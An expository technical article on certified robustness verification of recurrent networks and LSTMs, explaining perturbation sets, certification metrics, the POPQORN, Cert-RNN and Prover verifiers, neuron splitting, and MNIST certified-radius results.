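# What certified robustness tests measure in recurrent networks for speech, text and images

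## Recurrent classifiers and what a robustness certificate states

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one piece at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each piece to the next. Each piece, called a frame, is a slice of an image, a short window of sound, or a word. After the last frame, a recurrent classifier turns its hidden state into one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Researchers have built such classifiers to recognise spoken commands and handwritten digits, sort questions by subject, and tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

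As with other neural networks, someone who knows the weights of these networks can often find a change to the input that is too small for a person to notice but changes the answer. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a speech classifier that mistakes a recording of the word "stop" for "go", which could cause an accident if the classifier were part of a traffic control system. Attacking a network can reveal such failures, but when one attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a set of allowed changes, and tries to prove that the answer stays the same for every changed version of the input. A successful proof is called a certificate.

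### How the network computes its scores

Write $x^{(k)}$ for the $k$-th frame of a sequence of $m$ frames, and $a^{(k)}$ for the hidden state after that frame. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, an early verifier for recurrent networks, define the plain version by two formulas:

$$a^{(k)} = \phi\left(W^{aa}a^{(k-1)} + W^{ax}x^{(k)} + b^{a}\right), \qquad z = W^{Fa}a^{(m)} + b^{F}.$$

The $W$ terms are tables of weights and the $b$ terms are lists of constants, all learned in training. The function $\phi$ acts on each number separately. It may be tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ holds the scores. The same update runs at every step, so a change to the first frame passes through all $m$ updates before it reaches the scores, while a change to the last frame passes through only one.

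Most of the certified results for speech and text concern a more elaborate design, the LSTM (long short-term memory). It carries a second list, the cell state $c$, and controls it with gates:

$$i^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{ix}x^{(k)} + W^{ia}a^{(k-1)} + b^{i}\right)$$
$$f^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{fx}x^{(k)} + W^{fa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{f}\right)$$
$$o^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{ox}x^{(k)} + W^{oa}a^{(k-1)} + b^{o}\right)$$
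$$g^{(k)} = \tanh\left(W^{gx}x^{(k)} + W^{ga}a^{(k-1)} + b^{g}\right)$$
$$c^{(k)} = f^{(k)} \odot c^{(k-1)} + i^{(k)} \odot g^{(k)}$$
$$a^{(k)} = o^{(k)} \odot \tanh\left(c^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-v})$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate $g$ is added, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the tanh of the new cell state passes to the hidden state. Suppose one entry of the cell state is 2.0, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.4. The new entry is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.0. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state receives 0.5 × tanh(2.0), or about 0.48.

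An LSTM is much harder to bound than a plain network because a change to the input simultaneously changes both factors of each product the LSTM computes.

### How images, recordings and reviews become frames

An image has no natural order in time, so the experimenter imposes one. The usual test images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Ryou and colleagues flatten each image into a list of 784 values and cut the list into equal frames. With seven frames, each holds 112 pixels, or four rows of the picture; with four frames, each holds 196. The experimenter chooses the number of frames, which determines how many updates a change must pass through. Ko and colleagues also use a version of the digits recorded as pen strokes, in which each frame is the displacement from the previous pen position, so altering one frame shifts everything drawn after it.

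A recording needs more preparation. For the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, whose recordings are sampled 8,000 times a second, Ryou and colleagues take windows of 256 samples (32 milliseconds) and start a new window every 200 samples. Within each window, they subtract 0.97 times the preceding sample from each sample, fade the edges, compute the power at each frequency, add up that power in ten bands spaced to match human hearing, and take logarithms. Each window becomes a frame of ten numbers, and a recording has 14.7 frames on average. The perturbation applies to the raw waveform, so the verifier has to track it through the squaring and the logarithm before it reaches the network. Successive windows overlap by 56 samples, so one altered sample can change two frames.

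In a review or a question, each word is a frame, represented by a list of numbers called a word vector. Ko and colleagues perturb the word vector, which is convenient because it can move by any small amount, just as a pixel can. But a real attacker types words, and almost every point near a given word vector corresponds to no word. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) lists attacks that substitute, insert, delete and swap words or characters. Inserting a word lengthens the sequence, which no small movement of the existing vectors can do.

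### The perturbation set

An adversarial example is a changed input, within some stated limit, that the network gets wrong although it got the original right. The stated limit defines the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions that a certificate must cover. In most studies the set is a ball around the original input $x_0$:

$$B_p(x_0, \varepsilon) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

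The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, so a ball of radius 0.01 allows each pixel to change independently by up to 0.01. The L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a frame of 112 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 but an L2 distance of about 0.106. Radii under the two measures are therefore not directly comparable, and an L2 radius of 0.1 is not evidence that a network is more robust than one with an L-infinity radius of 0.01.

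For sequences, Ko and colleagues give each frame its own ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and point out that an input of $m$ frames can then change by up to $m^{1/p}\varepsilon$ in total under the $L_p$ norm. Under L-infinity this limit is $\varepsilon$ for any number of frames. Under L2 it is $2\varepsilon$ for four frames and about $3.7\varepsilon$ for fourteen, so the same radius permits a larger total change when the experimenter divides the same picture into more frames.

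The set may also let only one frame move (a one-frame perturbation) or let all of them move (an all-frame perturbation). Ko and colleagues study both because camera noise affects every frame, whereas an attacker who wants to escape notice in a text changes as few words as possible. Ryou and colleagues consider the all-frame version the more natural assumption about an attacker. It is also harder to certify, since a proof that covers all frames moving by $\varepsilon$ also covers any single frame moving by $\varepsilon$, but the reverse does not hold.

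For sound, Ryou and colleagues keep the L-infinity ball but state its size in decibels relative to the recording. The figure is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the largest sample in the perturbation, minus the same quantity for the recording. At −80 dB the perturbation peaks at one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak, and at −100 dB at one hundred-thousandth. A figure closer to zero means a louder perturbation, and the same figure allows a larger absolute change to a loud recording than to a quiet one.

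### The condition to prove

Let $t$ be the true class and $S$ the perturbation set. The network is robust at this input if the true class keeps the highest score everywhere in $S$:

$$\min_{X \in S}\left(z_t(X) - z_i(X)\right) > 0 \quad \text{for every class } i \neq t.$$

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of certified robustness, describes verification as a search for the smallest margin between the true class and each other class. There is no certificate if any of these margins could fall to zero. A digit classifier has nine margins to check, a film-review classifier has one, and a classifier for the 35 words of the Google Speech Commands dataset has 34.

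The set contains infinitely many inputs, so no program can try them all. Verifiers like the one Ko and colleagues built instead compute a lower bound on the margin, using relaxations (simpler shapes, such as a pair of planes, that enclose each nonlinear function). A positive lower bound is enough, because the true minimum margin cannot be lower than the bound.

Whether a verifier can certify an input depends partly on how it bounds the margin. Ko and colleagues bound each score separately and check whether the lowest possible score of the true class exceeds the highest possible score of every rival. Suppose the true class scores between 4 and 6, a rival scores between 3 and 5, and the two rise and fall together so that the margin is always 1. The test still fails because the separate ranges overlap. Ryou and colleagues bound the difference between the scores directly, which avoids this source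 of imprecision.

A certificate covers one input and its perturbation set. It does not cover another speaker's recording of the same word, or types of change the set leaves out, such as added echo.

### Why "not certified" does not mean "not robust"

A verifier is sound if every "certified" answer it gives is true. It is complete if it certifies every input that is in fact robust, and incomplete if it may fail on some of them. Li and colleagues put completeness from the other side: when a complete verifier answers "not verified", an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist. They also explain why so few verifiers have this property. Complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of known methods can explode as the network grows. Researchers who want to handle networks of ordinary size give up completeness and keep soundness. (Certificates based on random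 sampling relax soundness slightly too, allowing a small stated chance of error.)

An incomplete verifier's failure to certify an input does not show that the input is fragile. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) describe a program that returns "Unknown" in such cases, and they illustrate the point with an invented input at a radius of 0.05. A first pass gives a lower bound of 0.18 on the true class's score and an upper bound of 0.21 on the best rival's, so the rival could still score higher. The verifier then analyzes the same network, input and radius again, this time splitting one neuron into two cases according to whether the number entering it is positive or negative. The true class's lower bound now exceeds the rival's upper bound in both cases, by 0.23 to 0.19 in one and 0.27 to 0.17 in the other, so the input is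 certified.

Papers use opposite names for this error, which can confuse anyone reading several of them. Lin and Hong call a robust input that goes uncertified a false negative, since for them the positive finding is robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey written from the standpoint of formal verification, calls the same error a false positive or false alarm, because the thing being detected is a failure.

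An adversarial example proves that a network is not robust at that input, but an attack that finds none may have been too weak. Attacks therefore tend to overestimate robustness, while verifiers tend to underestimate it, as Li and colleagues observe. The true figure lies somewhere between the two estimates.

### What a published figure counts

Five things determine a published result: the network, the inputs tested, the perturbation set, the verifier and the metric. Retraining the network changes the result, and so does running a tighter verifier on the old weights. The choice of inputs is easy to overlook. Ryou and colleagues, for instance, test only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, so their percentages exclude its errors on unperturbed inputs.

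Three metrics are common. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size at which a given verifier can certify a given input. Ko and colleagues find it by binary search. They guess a radius and compute the bounds, then shrink the radius if any other class's upper bound reaches the true class's lower bound and enlarge it otherwise, repeating until the guesses settle. The certified rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that are certified at a fixed perturbation size. Certified accuracy is the share of all test inputs that are correctly classified and certified. Papers do not always use these names. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports "verification accuracy", and readers have to check which inputs such a figure counts before comparing it with another.

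An invented example shows how far the metrics can diverge. Take 100 test inputs and an L-infinity radius of 0.01.

| Outcome | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before any change | 20 |
| Correct and certified | 40 |
| Correct, but an attack finds an adversarial example | 20 |
| Correct, with neither a certificate nor a successful attack | 20 |

The network classifies 80 of the 100 inputs correctly, and the verifier certifies 40 of those 80. The certified rate is therefore 40/80, or 50%, and the certified accuracy is 40/100, or 40%. The attack succeeds on 20 of the 80 correctly classified inputs, so the accuracy under attack is 60/100, or 60%. The network's true robust accuracy at this radius lies between 40% and 60%, depending on how many of the 20 inputs that were neither certified nor successfully attacked are robust. A tighter verifier might certify some of them, and a stronger attack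 might succeed on others.

Now call this network A and compare it with a network B, which also classifies 80 of the 100 inputs correctly. Suppose that the verifier finds these radii:

| | Certified radii of the 80 correct inputs | Mean radius | Certified rate at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40 inputs at 0.012, 40 at 0.002 | 0.007 | 50% |
| Network B | 20 inputs at 0.040, 60 at 0.004 | 0.013 | 25% |

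B's mean radius is almost twice A's, but its certified rate at 0.01 is half of A's, because a few inputs with very large radii raise B's mean while most of its inputs fall below the threshold. The certified rate also depends on the threshold. At 0.003 the verifier certifies all of B's correctly classified inputs and half of A's, and at 0.02 it certifies a quarter of B's and none of A's. If a paper reports only the mean radius, or only the rate at one perturbation size, readers cannot calculate the other.

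## How verifiers bound a recurrent network and where they lose precision

The way to get a lower bound on the margin with the least computation is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each number in a frame starts as a range, such as 0.49 to 0.51. To find the largest value a weighted sum could reach, the verifier takes the high end of every input with a positive weight and the low end of every input with a negative weight. Swapping the ends gives the smallest value. Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU never decrease, so applying them to both ends of a range gives the range of the result. When two ranges are multiplied, the smallest and largest possible results are among the four products of their endpoints. After the last update, every score has a range, and the whole process takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once.

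Interval bounds of this kind are sound but often very loose, because they ignore how values depend on one another. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x - x$ is zero, but subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 2. Recurrence compounds this looseness. Suppose a network has two hidden numbers, no activation function, and an update that rotates the pair by 45 degrees. If each number starts within 0.01 of zero, eight updates return both to their starting values, but the interval bounds grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at every update and reach ±0.16.

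### Linear bounds carried back to the input

A verifier can avoid much of this loss of precision by writing each quantity as a linear expression in earlier quantities and substituting numbers only when it reaches the input. In the rotating example, the eight rotations multiply out to no rotation, so the bound is exactly ±0.01.

Activation functions are not linear, so the verifier encloses each one between two lines. Suppose the number $v$ entering a neuron lies between $l$ and $u$. The verifier needs slopes $\alpha$ and intercepts $\beta$ with

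$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L \le \phi(v) \le \alpha_U v + \beta_U \quad \text{for } l \le v \le u.$$

If the range lies on one side of zero, ReLU is a straight line there and no precision is lost. If the range crosses zero, Lin and Hong give both lines the slope $u/(u-l)$, with intercept 0 for the lower line and $-lu/(u-l)$ for the upper. For a range of −0.04 to 0.09, the slope is 0.69 and the gap between the lines, called relaxation error, is 0.028 throughout.

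Ko and colleagues derive the bound for a plain network with two steps, and longer sequences repeat the same move. Write $y^{(k)} = W^{aa}a^{(k-1)} + W^{ax}x^{(k)} + b^a$ for the numbers entering the neurons at step $k$. The score of class $j$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi(y^{(2)})$. To bound it from above, the verifier replaces each entry with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. Let $\Lambda^{(2)}$ be the resulting row of coefficients (weight times slope) and $\eta^{(2)}$ the sum of weights times intercepts. Substituting the definition of $y^{(2)}$ gives

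$$z_j \le \Lambda^{(2)}W^{aa}a^{(1)} + \Lambda^{(2)}W^{ax}x^{(2)} + \Lambda^{(2)}b^a + \eta^{(2)} + b^F_j.$$

Only $a^{(1)} = \phi(y^{(1)})$ is still nonlinear, and its weights are now $\Lambda^{(2)}W^{aa}$. Replacing it in the same way gives $\Lambda^{(1)}$ and $\eta^{(1)}$ and leaves an expression that is linear in both frames.

It remains to find the worst frames in the perturbation set. For a row of coefficients $w$ and a change $d$, Hölder's inequality states that $w \cdot d \le \|w\|_q \|d\|_p$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some change reaches this limit. The norm with subscript $q$ is the dual norm. With coefficients (3, −4) and a radius of 0.1, an L-infinity change can raise the sum by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, and an L2 change by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The upper bound on the score is therefore

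$$\gamma^U_j = \Lambda^{(1)}W^{aa}a^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{2}\left(\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}x^{(k)}_0 + \varepsilon\,\|\Lambda^{(k)}W^{ax}\|_q + \Lambda^{(k)}b^a + \eta^{(k)}\right) + b^F_j.$$

Each frame has its own $\varepsilon$ term, so for a one-frame perturbation the verifier keeps only the perturbed frame's term. The lower bound has the same form, with the choice of lines reversed and the $\varepsilon$ terms subtracted.

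The verifier must first find the ranges $l$ and $u$, because the lines depend on them. It works forward from the first step, treating each hidden neuron as if it were an output. The ranges themselves depend on $\varepsilon$, so the formula cannot simply be solved for the largest safe radius, and Ko and colleagues search for that radius by trial instead.

### Why an LSTM needs planes

Of the three products in an LSTM update, the forget gate's has the form $\sigma(v)z$, and those of the input and output gates have the form $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, where $v$ is the number entering the gate. Each is a surface over two variables, so the verifier needs a plane below it and a plane above it:

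$$A_L v + B_L z + C_L \le \sigma(v)\tanh(z) \le A_U v + B_U z + C_U.$$

Ko and colleagues point out that at least one such pair of planes always exists, since one flat plane can sit at the surface's minimum and another at its maximum. But flat planes don't depend on $v$ or $z$, so they have the same weakness as intervals. Tilted planes keep the link to the input, but good ones are hard to find. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each have a formula for the best pair of lines, but Ryou and colleagues explain that no such formula exists for these surfaces, which are neither convex nor concave. Finding the best lower plane for $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ requires solving a problem in six unknowns.

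Verifiers of this kind also lose precision, whichever planes they choose, because they fit the planes over a rectangle with separate ranges for $v$ and $z$. In the network, $v$ and $z$ are related because both depend on the same frame and the same earlier state. The pairs that can occur therefore fill only part of the rectangle, but the planes must also hold in the corners, where no pair can occur.

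### POPQORN: planes found by gradient descent

Ko and colleagues use gradient descent to find each plane, under the constraint that it stays on its side of the surface. Their verifier, POPQORN, then works backwards as in the plain network. It replaces the output gate's product with a plane, which leaves a linear expression in the number entering the output gate and in the cell state. It then replaces the other two products, which are in the cell state, with planes too. Substituting the definitions of the gates leaves an expression in the current frame, the previous hidden state and the previous cell state, which the verifier carries back to the previous time step.

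The method is general enough to cover GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM), but it is slow. An LSTM with 32 hidden units reading 14 frames computes 1,344 products. The verifier must compute two planes for each product, and new planes at every radius it tries. Ryou and colleagues add that the descent is not guaranteed to converge to the best plane.

In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues raise a different objection, that POPQORN relies on interval arithmetic and so loses the correlation between variables. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation above, in which tilted planes carry coefficients back to the input. But the criticism does apply where POPQORN uses separate ranges to place its planes, and where it compares separate ranges for the scores at the end.

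### Cert-RNN: zonotopes and planes chosen by case

Cert-RNN, the verifier that Du and colleagues built, works forwards and represents the possible hidden states as a zonotope. This is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by an error term that may take any value from −1 to 1:

$$h = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 e_1 + \dots + \alpha_N e_N, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1.$$

Two numbers that depend on the same input share its error term, so if $x = e_1$ then $x - x$ is zero. The verifier computes weighted sums of zonotopes exactly, but it has to approximate a nonlinear function by enclosing it between two parallel lines or planes, with intercepts $C_1$ and $C_2$. The result is a linear expression plus one new error term whose coefficient is half the gap, $(C_2 - C_1)/2$. Du and colleagues choose the slope that minimizes this coefficient. Requiring parallel planes makes this method more restrictive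 than POPQORN, whose upper and lower planes can have different slopes.

Du and colleagues' worked example has two hidden units, a single frame (1, −1) and an L-infinity radius of 1. The input to the first unit's tanh is $-2 + 2e_2$, which ranges from −4 to 0. Cert-RNN uses the slope of the straight line joining the two ends of the curve, 0.25, which gives the new error term a coefficient of 0.27. DeepZ, an earlier zonotope verifier for networks without recurrence, uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends, 0.0013, which gives a coefficient of 0.50. Despite its smaller error term, Cert-RNN produces a wider output range. Its lines allow values down to −1.54, while DeepZ's lines give almost exactly the true range of −1.00 to 0. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the smallest new error term does not always give the output zonotope with the smallest range.

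The printed formula leaves out the midpoint, $(C_1 + C_2)/2$. In this example, it puts the second score between 0.99 and 1.37, although the network computes 1.995 for the unchanged input. With the midpoints restored, the first score lies between −1.54 and 0 and the second between 1.76 and 2.14, so the input is still certified. The error may be only in the write-up.

Du and colleagues give a coarse method and a fine one for bounding the products in an LSTM. The coarse method bounds the sigmoid and the tanh separately, then bounds their product. If the sigmoid value $s$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the tanh value $t$ between −0.5 and 0.5, the product lies within 0.05 of $0.5t$. In general, the gap between the upper and lower bounding planes is half the product of the widths of the two intervals. This method loses precision because each gate product adds three new error terms, from the sigmoid,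 the tanh and the multiplication. Du and colleagues say the error triples, or doubles when a sigmoid multiplies a state.

The fine method encloses $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ in a single step, adding one error term. The formula for the planes depends on whether each of the two ranges is positive, negative or crosses zero, which makes nine cases, several of them mirror images of one another. When both ranges are positive, for instance, the planes run parallel to the two diagonals that join opposite corners of the surface, and

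$$A = \frac{(\sigma(u_v) - \sigma(l_v))(\tanh u_z + \tanh l_z)}{2(u_v - l_v)}, \qquad B = \frac{(\sigma(u_v) + \sigma(l_v))(\tanh u_z - \tanh l_z)}{2(u_z - l_z)}.$$

The lower plane passes through two opposite corners, and the upper plane touches the surface at a point of tangency. The product of a sigmoid and a state needs only three cases, because a sigmoid is never negative. Cert-RNN computes the planes from formulas, so it doesn't have to run gradient descent repeatedly as POPQORN does. In the last step, though, Cert-RNN bounds each score separately, as POPQORN does, so it does not use the error terms that two scores share.

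### Prover: sampled points, an exact correction and a learned mix

Prover, the verifier from Ryou and colleagues, carries linear bounds back to the input, as POPQORN does. It differs in how it finds the bounding planes and in what it does when the first set fails.

To find a lower plane for $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, Prover samples random points from the rectangle (100 in the published experiments). It then finds the plane that stays below the surface at every sampled point and has the smallest total distance to the surface at those points. This is a linear program in three unknowns, $A$, $B$ and $C$, which standard software solves quickly and exactly.

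The plane may still poke through the surface between the sampled points. Prover therefore computes the smallest value of

$$F(v,z) = \sigma(v)\tanh(z) - (Av + Bz + C)$$

over the whole rectangle and adds it to $C$. If the plane breaks through by at most 0.02, the smallest value is −0.02 and the plane moves down by that amount. The smallest value has to be exact, or soundness is gone. Fermat's theorem on stationary points supplies it, because a smooth function on a closed rectangle has its minimum at a corner or at a point where the relevant slopes are zero. With $s = \sigma(v)$, the candidates are:

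- the four corners;
- on an edge where $v$ is fixed, the solutions of $1 - \tanh^2(z) = B/s$;
- on an edge where $z$ is fixed, the solutions of $s(1-s) = A/\tanh(z)$;
- inside the rectangle, the solutions of $s^4 - (2+B)s^3 + (1+2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0$.

Prover evaluates $F$ at each of these few points and takes the lowest value. For $\sigma(v)z$, even fewer points need checking, because any interior point with zero slopes is a saddle, so only the corners and the edges with fixed $z$ matter. The random sampling thus affects how tight the plane is, but not whether it is valid. With more samples, the plane approaches the best possible one with high probability.

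But the plane that best fits its own surface may not give the best bound on the margin at the network's output, as researchers had already found for ReLU networks. Prover therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound. One uses points from the whole rectangle, and the other four each use points from one of the four triangles made by cutting the rectangle along either diagonal. Prover then shifts each candidate until it is a valid bound over the whole rectangle. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane if the weights are positive and add up to one, so Prover can adjust the weights within those limits without losing soundness.

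Prover starts from random weights, carries the bounds back to the input, and computes a lower bound on the margin between the true class and one rival class. It then adjusts all these weights across the network by gradient descent to raise that bound, stopping when the bound is positive or after 100 rounds, and repeats the process for each rival. POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but it optimizes each plane separately, while Prover optimizes all the planes together to raise the bound on the margin.

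### A single cell worked through

Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with one LSTM cell that has two units, no earlier state, and one input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. The same number enters every gate of a unit: $v_1 = x$ in the first and $v_2 = 0.5x + 1$ in the second. Each unit computes

$$c = \sigma(v)\tanh(v), \qquad h = \sigma(v)\tanh(c).$$

The outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the class scores. The second class is correct, so the verifier has to prove that the margin $h_2 - h_1$ is positive. Direct calculation shows that the smallest margin is about 0.10, at $x = 1.2$, so the cell is robust.

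The linear program and the offset correction give these planes:

$$h_2 \ge 0.04v_2 + 0.46c_2 + 0.01, \qquad h_1 \le -0.09v_1 + 0.66c_1 + 0.14,$$
$$c_2 \ge 0.34v_2 + 0.09, \qquad c_1 \le 0.34v_1 + 0.25.$$

Substituting the second line into the first and collecting terms leaves

$$h_2 - h_1 \ge -0.04x - 0.06,$$

which is about −0.10 at $x = 1.2$. Ryou and colleagues report −0.11, and the difference is a matter of rounding. Either way the bound is negative and there is no certificate, even though each plane is the best fit to its own surface. (They print an interval for $c_2$ that stops at 0.62, while the cell reaches 0.77. The planes themselves hold over the range the cell covers.)

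Of the five candidate lower planes for $h_2$, three coincide with the one above. The other two are both $0.13v_2 + 0.63c_2 - 0.17$, which is steeper. At $x = 1.2$, where the margin is smallest, $h_2$ is 0.54. The best-fit plane gives 0.43 there and the steeper one 0.52. At $x = -1.2$ the steeper plane does worse, falling 0.11 short of the true value, but the true margin at that end is 0.18, so there is room to spare. Gradient descent puts 69% of the weight on the steeper plane, and the mix is

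$$h_2 \ge 0.10v_2 + 0.58c_2 - 0.11.$$

Similar changes to the other bounds raise the proven margin to 0.01, which certifies the cell, even though the network and inputs are unchanged. This margin is a poor measure of how robust the cell is, because the search may stop once the bound is above zero.

### How error passes from step to step

In a recurrent network, a loose bound at one step loosens the bounds at every later step, partly because the gap between the lines around a neuron enters the next update, where the recurrent weights multiply it. In a simplified calculation, if every step adds a gap $g$ and each update multiplies the accumulated gap by a factor $r$ that depends on those weights, the total gap after $m$ steps is $g(1 + r + \dots + r^{m-1})$.

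| Multiplier $r$ | Total gap after 4 steps | Total gap after 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.0 $g$ | 4.8 $g$ |
| 1.2 | 5.4 $g$ | 59 $g$ |

The table leaves out a second effect, which is that $g$ itself tends to grow along the sequence. The verifier uses the bounds from one step to compute the ranges at the next, and the wider a range is, the worse the verifier's lines or planes fit. Wider ranges also cross zero more often, and ReLU loses precision only on ranges that cross zero.

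A verifier has more places to lose precision at each step of an LSTM. Lin and Hong count four additional gate relaxations for every added frame. Du and colleagues suspect that the error from multiplication is amplified as it passes through the steps, and that this makes their certified radii smaller for LSTMs than for plain networks. They did not run a test to distinguish this from the other explanation, that the LSTMs are in fact easier to fool. Similarly, when a certified radius shrinks as sequences get longer, the network may be more fragile, the bounds may be looser, or both.

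### Splitting neurons

By splitting a neuron whose range crosses zero, Lin and Hong attack the error where it arises. On both the positive and the negative branch ReLU is a straight line, so the gap at that neuron vanishes. The program then recomputes the bounds for all later steps, and it certifies the input only if both branches pass. (Prover's triangles are a different device: they decide where to sample points, and they never divide the problem.)

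In the earlier invented example, where one split turned a failure into a certificate, two neurons have ranges that cross zero. The neuron at step 1 ranges from −0.04 to 0.09, and the one at step 2 from −0.02 to 0.05. The program splits the step 1 neuron because its gap is twice as large (0.028 against 0.014) and because it also feeds into step 2.

A real network may have hundreds of candidates for splitting. Lin and Hong use SHAP to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributes to the true class's score. They then split the top five in time order, so that early splits can tighten later ranges. SHAP measures a neuron's influence but not its relaxation error, so an influential neuron with almost no error can take one of the five places.

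Splitting the input range at a single point cannot make the bounds on sigmoid or tanh exact. For these functions, Lin and Hong choose the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower curves of the two halves. They can also leave the range whole, so the area never increases. But area is a local measure, and the tightest local fit does not always give the best margin, as with Prover's cell. In an LSTM, the verifier must still bound a product after splitting a gate's range, but over a smaller rectangle.

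Even with an exact line for every ReLU neuron, the bound can still be loose, because the printed formula for a branch takes the worst case over the whole perturbation set, including inputs that belong to the other branch. Suppose the margin is $\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.1$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, so its minimum is 0.1. On the positive branch, the formula replaces $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ but still lets $x$ fall to −1, which gives a bound of −0.9. To avoid this, a program would have to restrict the inputs, as well as the neuron, to the branch.

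The number of branches can double with each further split. A plain network with 64 hidden units reading 14 frames has 896 neurons, and splitting all of them would produce $2^{896}$ branches. Lin and Hong cap refinements at 31, the number of splits in a full binary tree five levels deep, so the verifier may return "Unknown" simply because it reached that limit.

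## Studies that report the largest certified perturbation on images and word vectors

The earliest studies in this field measure each input's certified radius, the largest perturbation for which the verifier can still certify it, and average the radii over the test inputs. This method does not require choosing a perturbation size in advance, which is useful when nobody knows what size would be reasonable. But the average is in the units of the input, so a radius in pixel brightness cannot be compared directly with a radius in word vector coordinates.

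### The search for the radius

A certificate at one radius covers every smaller radius, so the search only has to find the point where certificates stop. Ko and colleagues define this point separately for each rival class. Let $\gamma^L_t(\varepsilon)$ be the proven lower bound on the true class's score at radius $\varepsilon$, and $\gamma^U_i(\varepsilon)$ the proven upper bound on the score of rival $i$. Then

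$$\hat\varepsilon_i = \max\{\varepsilon : \gamma^L_t(\varepsilon) \ge \gamma^U_i(\varepsilon)\}, \qquad \varepsilon^* = \min_{i \ne t}\hat\varepsilon_i.$$

If a network is certified not to classify a picture of a 4 as a 9 under perturbations up to 0.02, or as a 0 under perturbations up to 0.05, the picture's certified radius is at most 0.02.

Du and colleagues' algorithm lets one frame vary and holds the others fixed. It first tests a radius of 0.5, then raises it by 0.25 if the verifier succeeds or lowers it by 0.25 if the verifier fails, and keeps halving the step until the step reaches 1/8192 (about 0.00012). After repeating this search for every frame, it takes a second minimum, over frames, so a sentence gets the radius of its weakest word.

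The algorithm as printed changes the radius once more after its last test and returns the new value without checking it, so the result is always 1/8192 above the largest radius the verifier has certified. The excess is trivial for a radius of 0.02, but it is about 7% of 0.0018, the smallest mean radius that Cert-RNN certified with one frame perturbed.

### POPQORN on handwritten digits

For their first experiment, Ko and colleagues trained seven plain networks and five LSTMs on MNIST digits cut into 4, 7 or 14 frames. They let all frames change at once and computed radii under L-infinity, L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). The only sample size in their account of the experiments is the 1,000 inputs for which they report running times of about four hours for LSTMs with four frames and a day for LSTMs with 14.

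They also attacked the same networks with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they adapted to sequences. The attack first searches for a perturbation that changes the answer, then tries to shrink it. They score an attack by the largest perturbation in any frame, so the score is comparable with a per-frame radius. Each cell below gives Ko and colleagues' mean certified radius, followed by the mean attack distance.

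| Network | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 4 frames, 32 units | 0.0190 / 0.26 | 0.2026 / 1.38 | 1.0551 / 5.16 |
| Plain, 4 frames, 64 units | 0.0219 / 0.30 | 0.2487 / 1.71 | 1.3199 / 6.93 |
| Plain, 4 frames, 128 units | 0.0243 / 0.35 | 0.2818 / 2.17 | 1.4362 / 8.89 |
| Plain, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.0131 / 0.24 | 0.1045 / 1.03 | 0.4492 / 2.94 |
| Plain, 7 frames, 64 units | 0.0131 / 0.27 | 0.1113 / 1.15 | 0.4499 / 3.43 |
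| Plain, 14 frames, 32 units | 0.0083 / 0.29 | 0.0493 / 0.76 | 0.1459 / 1.63 |
| Plain, 14 frames, 64 units | 0.0087 / 0.33 | 0.0526 / 0.93 | 0.1578 / 2.11 |
| LSTM, 4 frames, 32 units | 0.0202 / 0.25 | 0.2321 / 1.33 | 1.1913 / 4.97 |
| LSTM, 4 frames, 64 units | 0.0218 / 0.29 | 0.2448 / 1.69 | 1.2644 / 6.69 |
| LSTM, 4 frames, 128 units | 0.0218 / 0.33 | 0.2491 / 1.94 | 1.2839 / 7.73 |
| LSTM, 7 frames, 32 units | 0.0165 / 0.26 | 0.1400 / 1.07 | 0.5680 / 3.23 |
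| LSTM, 14 frames, 32 units | 0.0099 / 0.31 | 0.0593 / 0.91 | 0.1805 / 2.00 |

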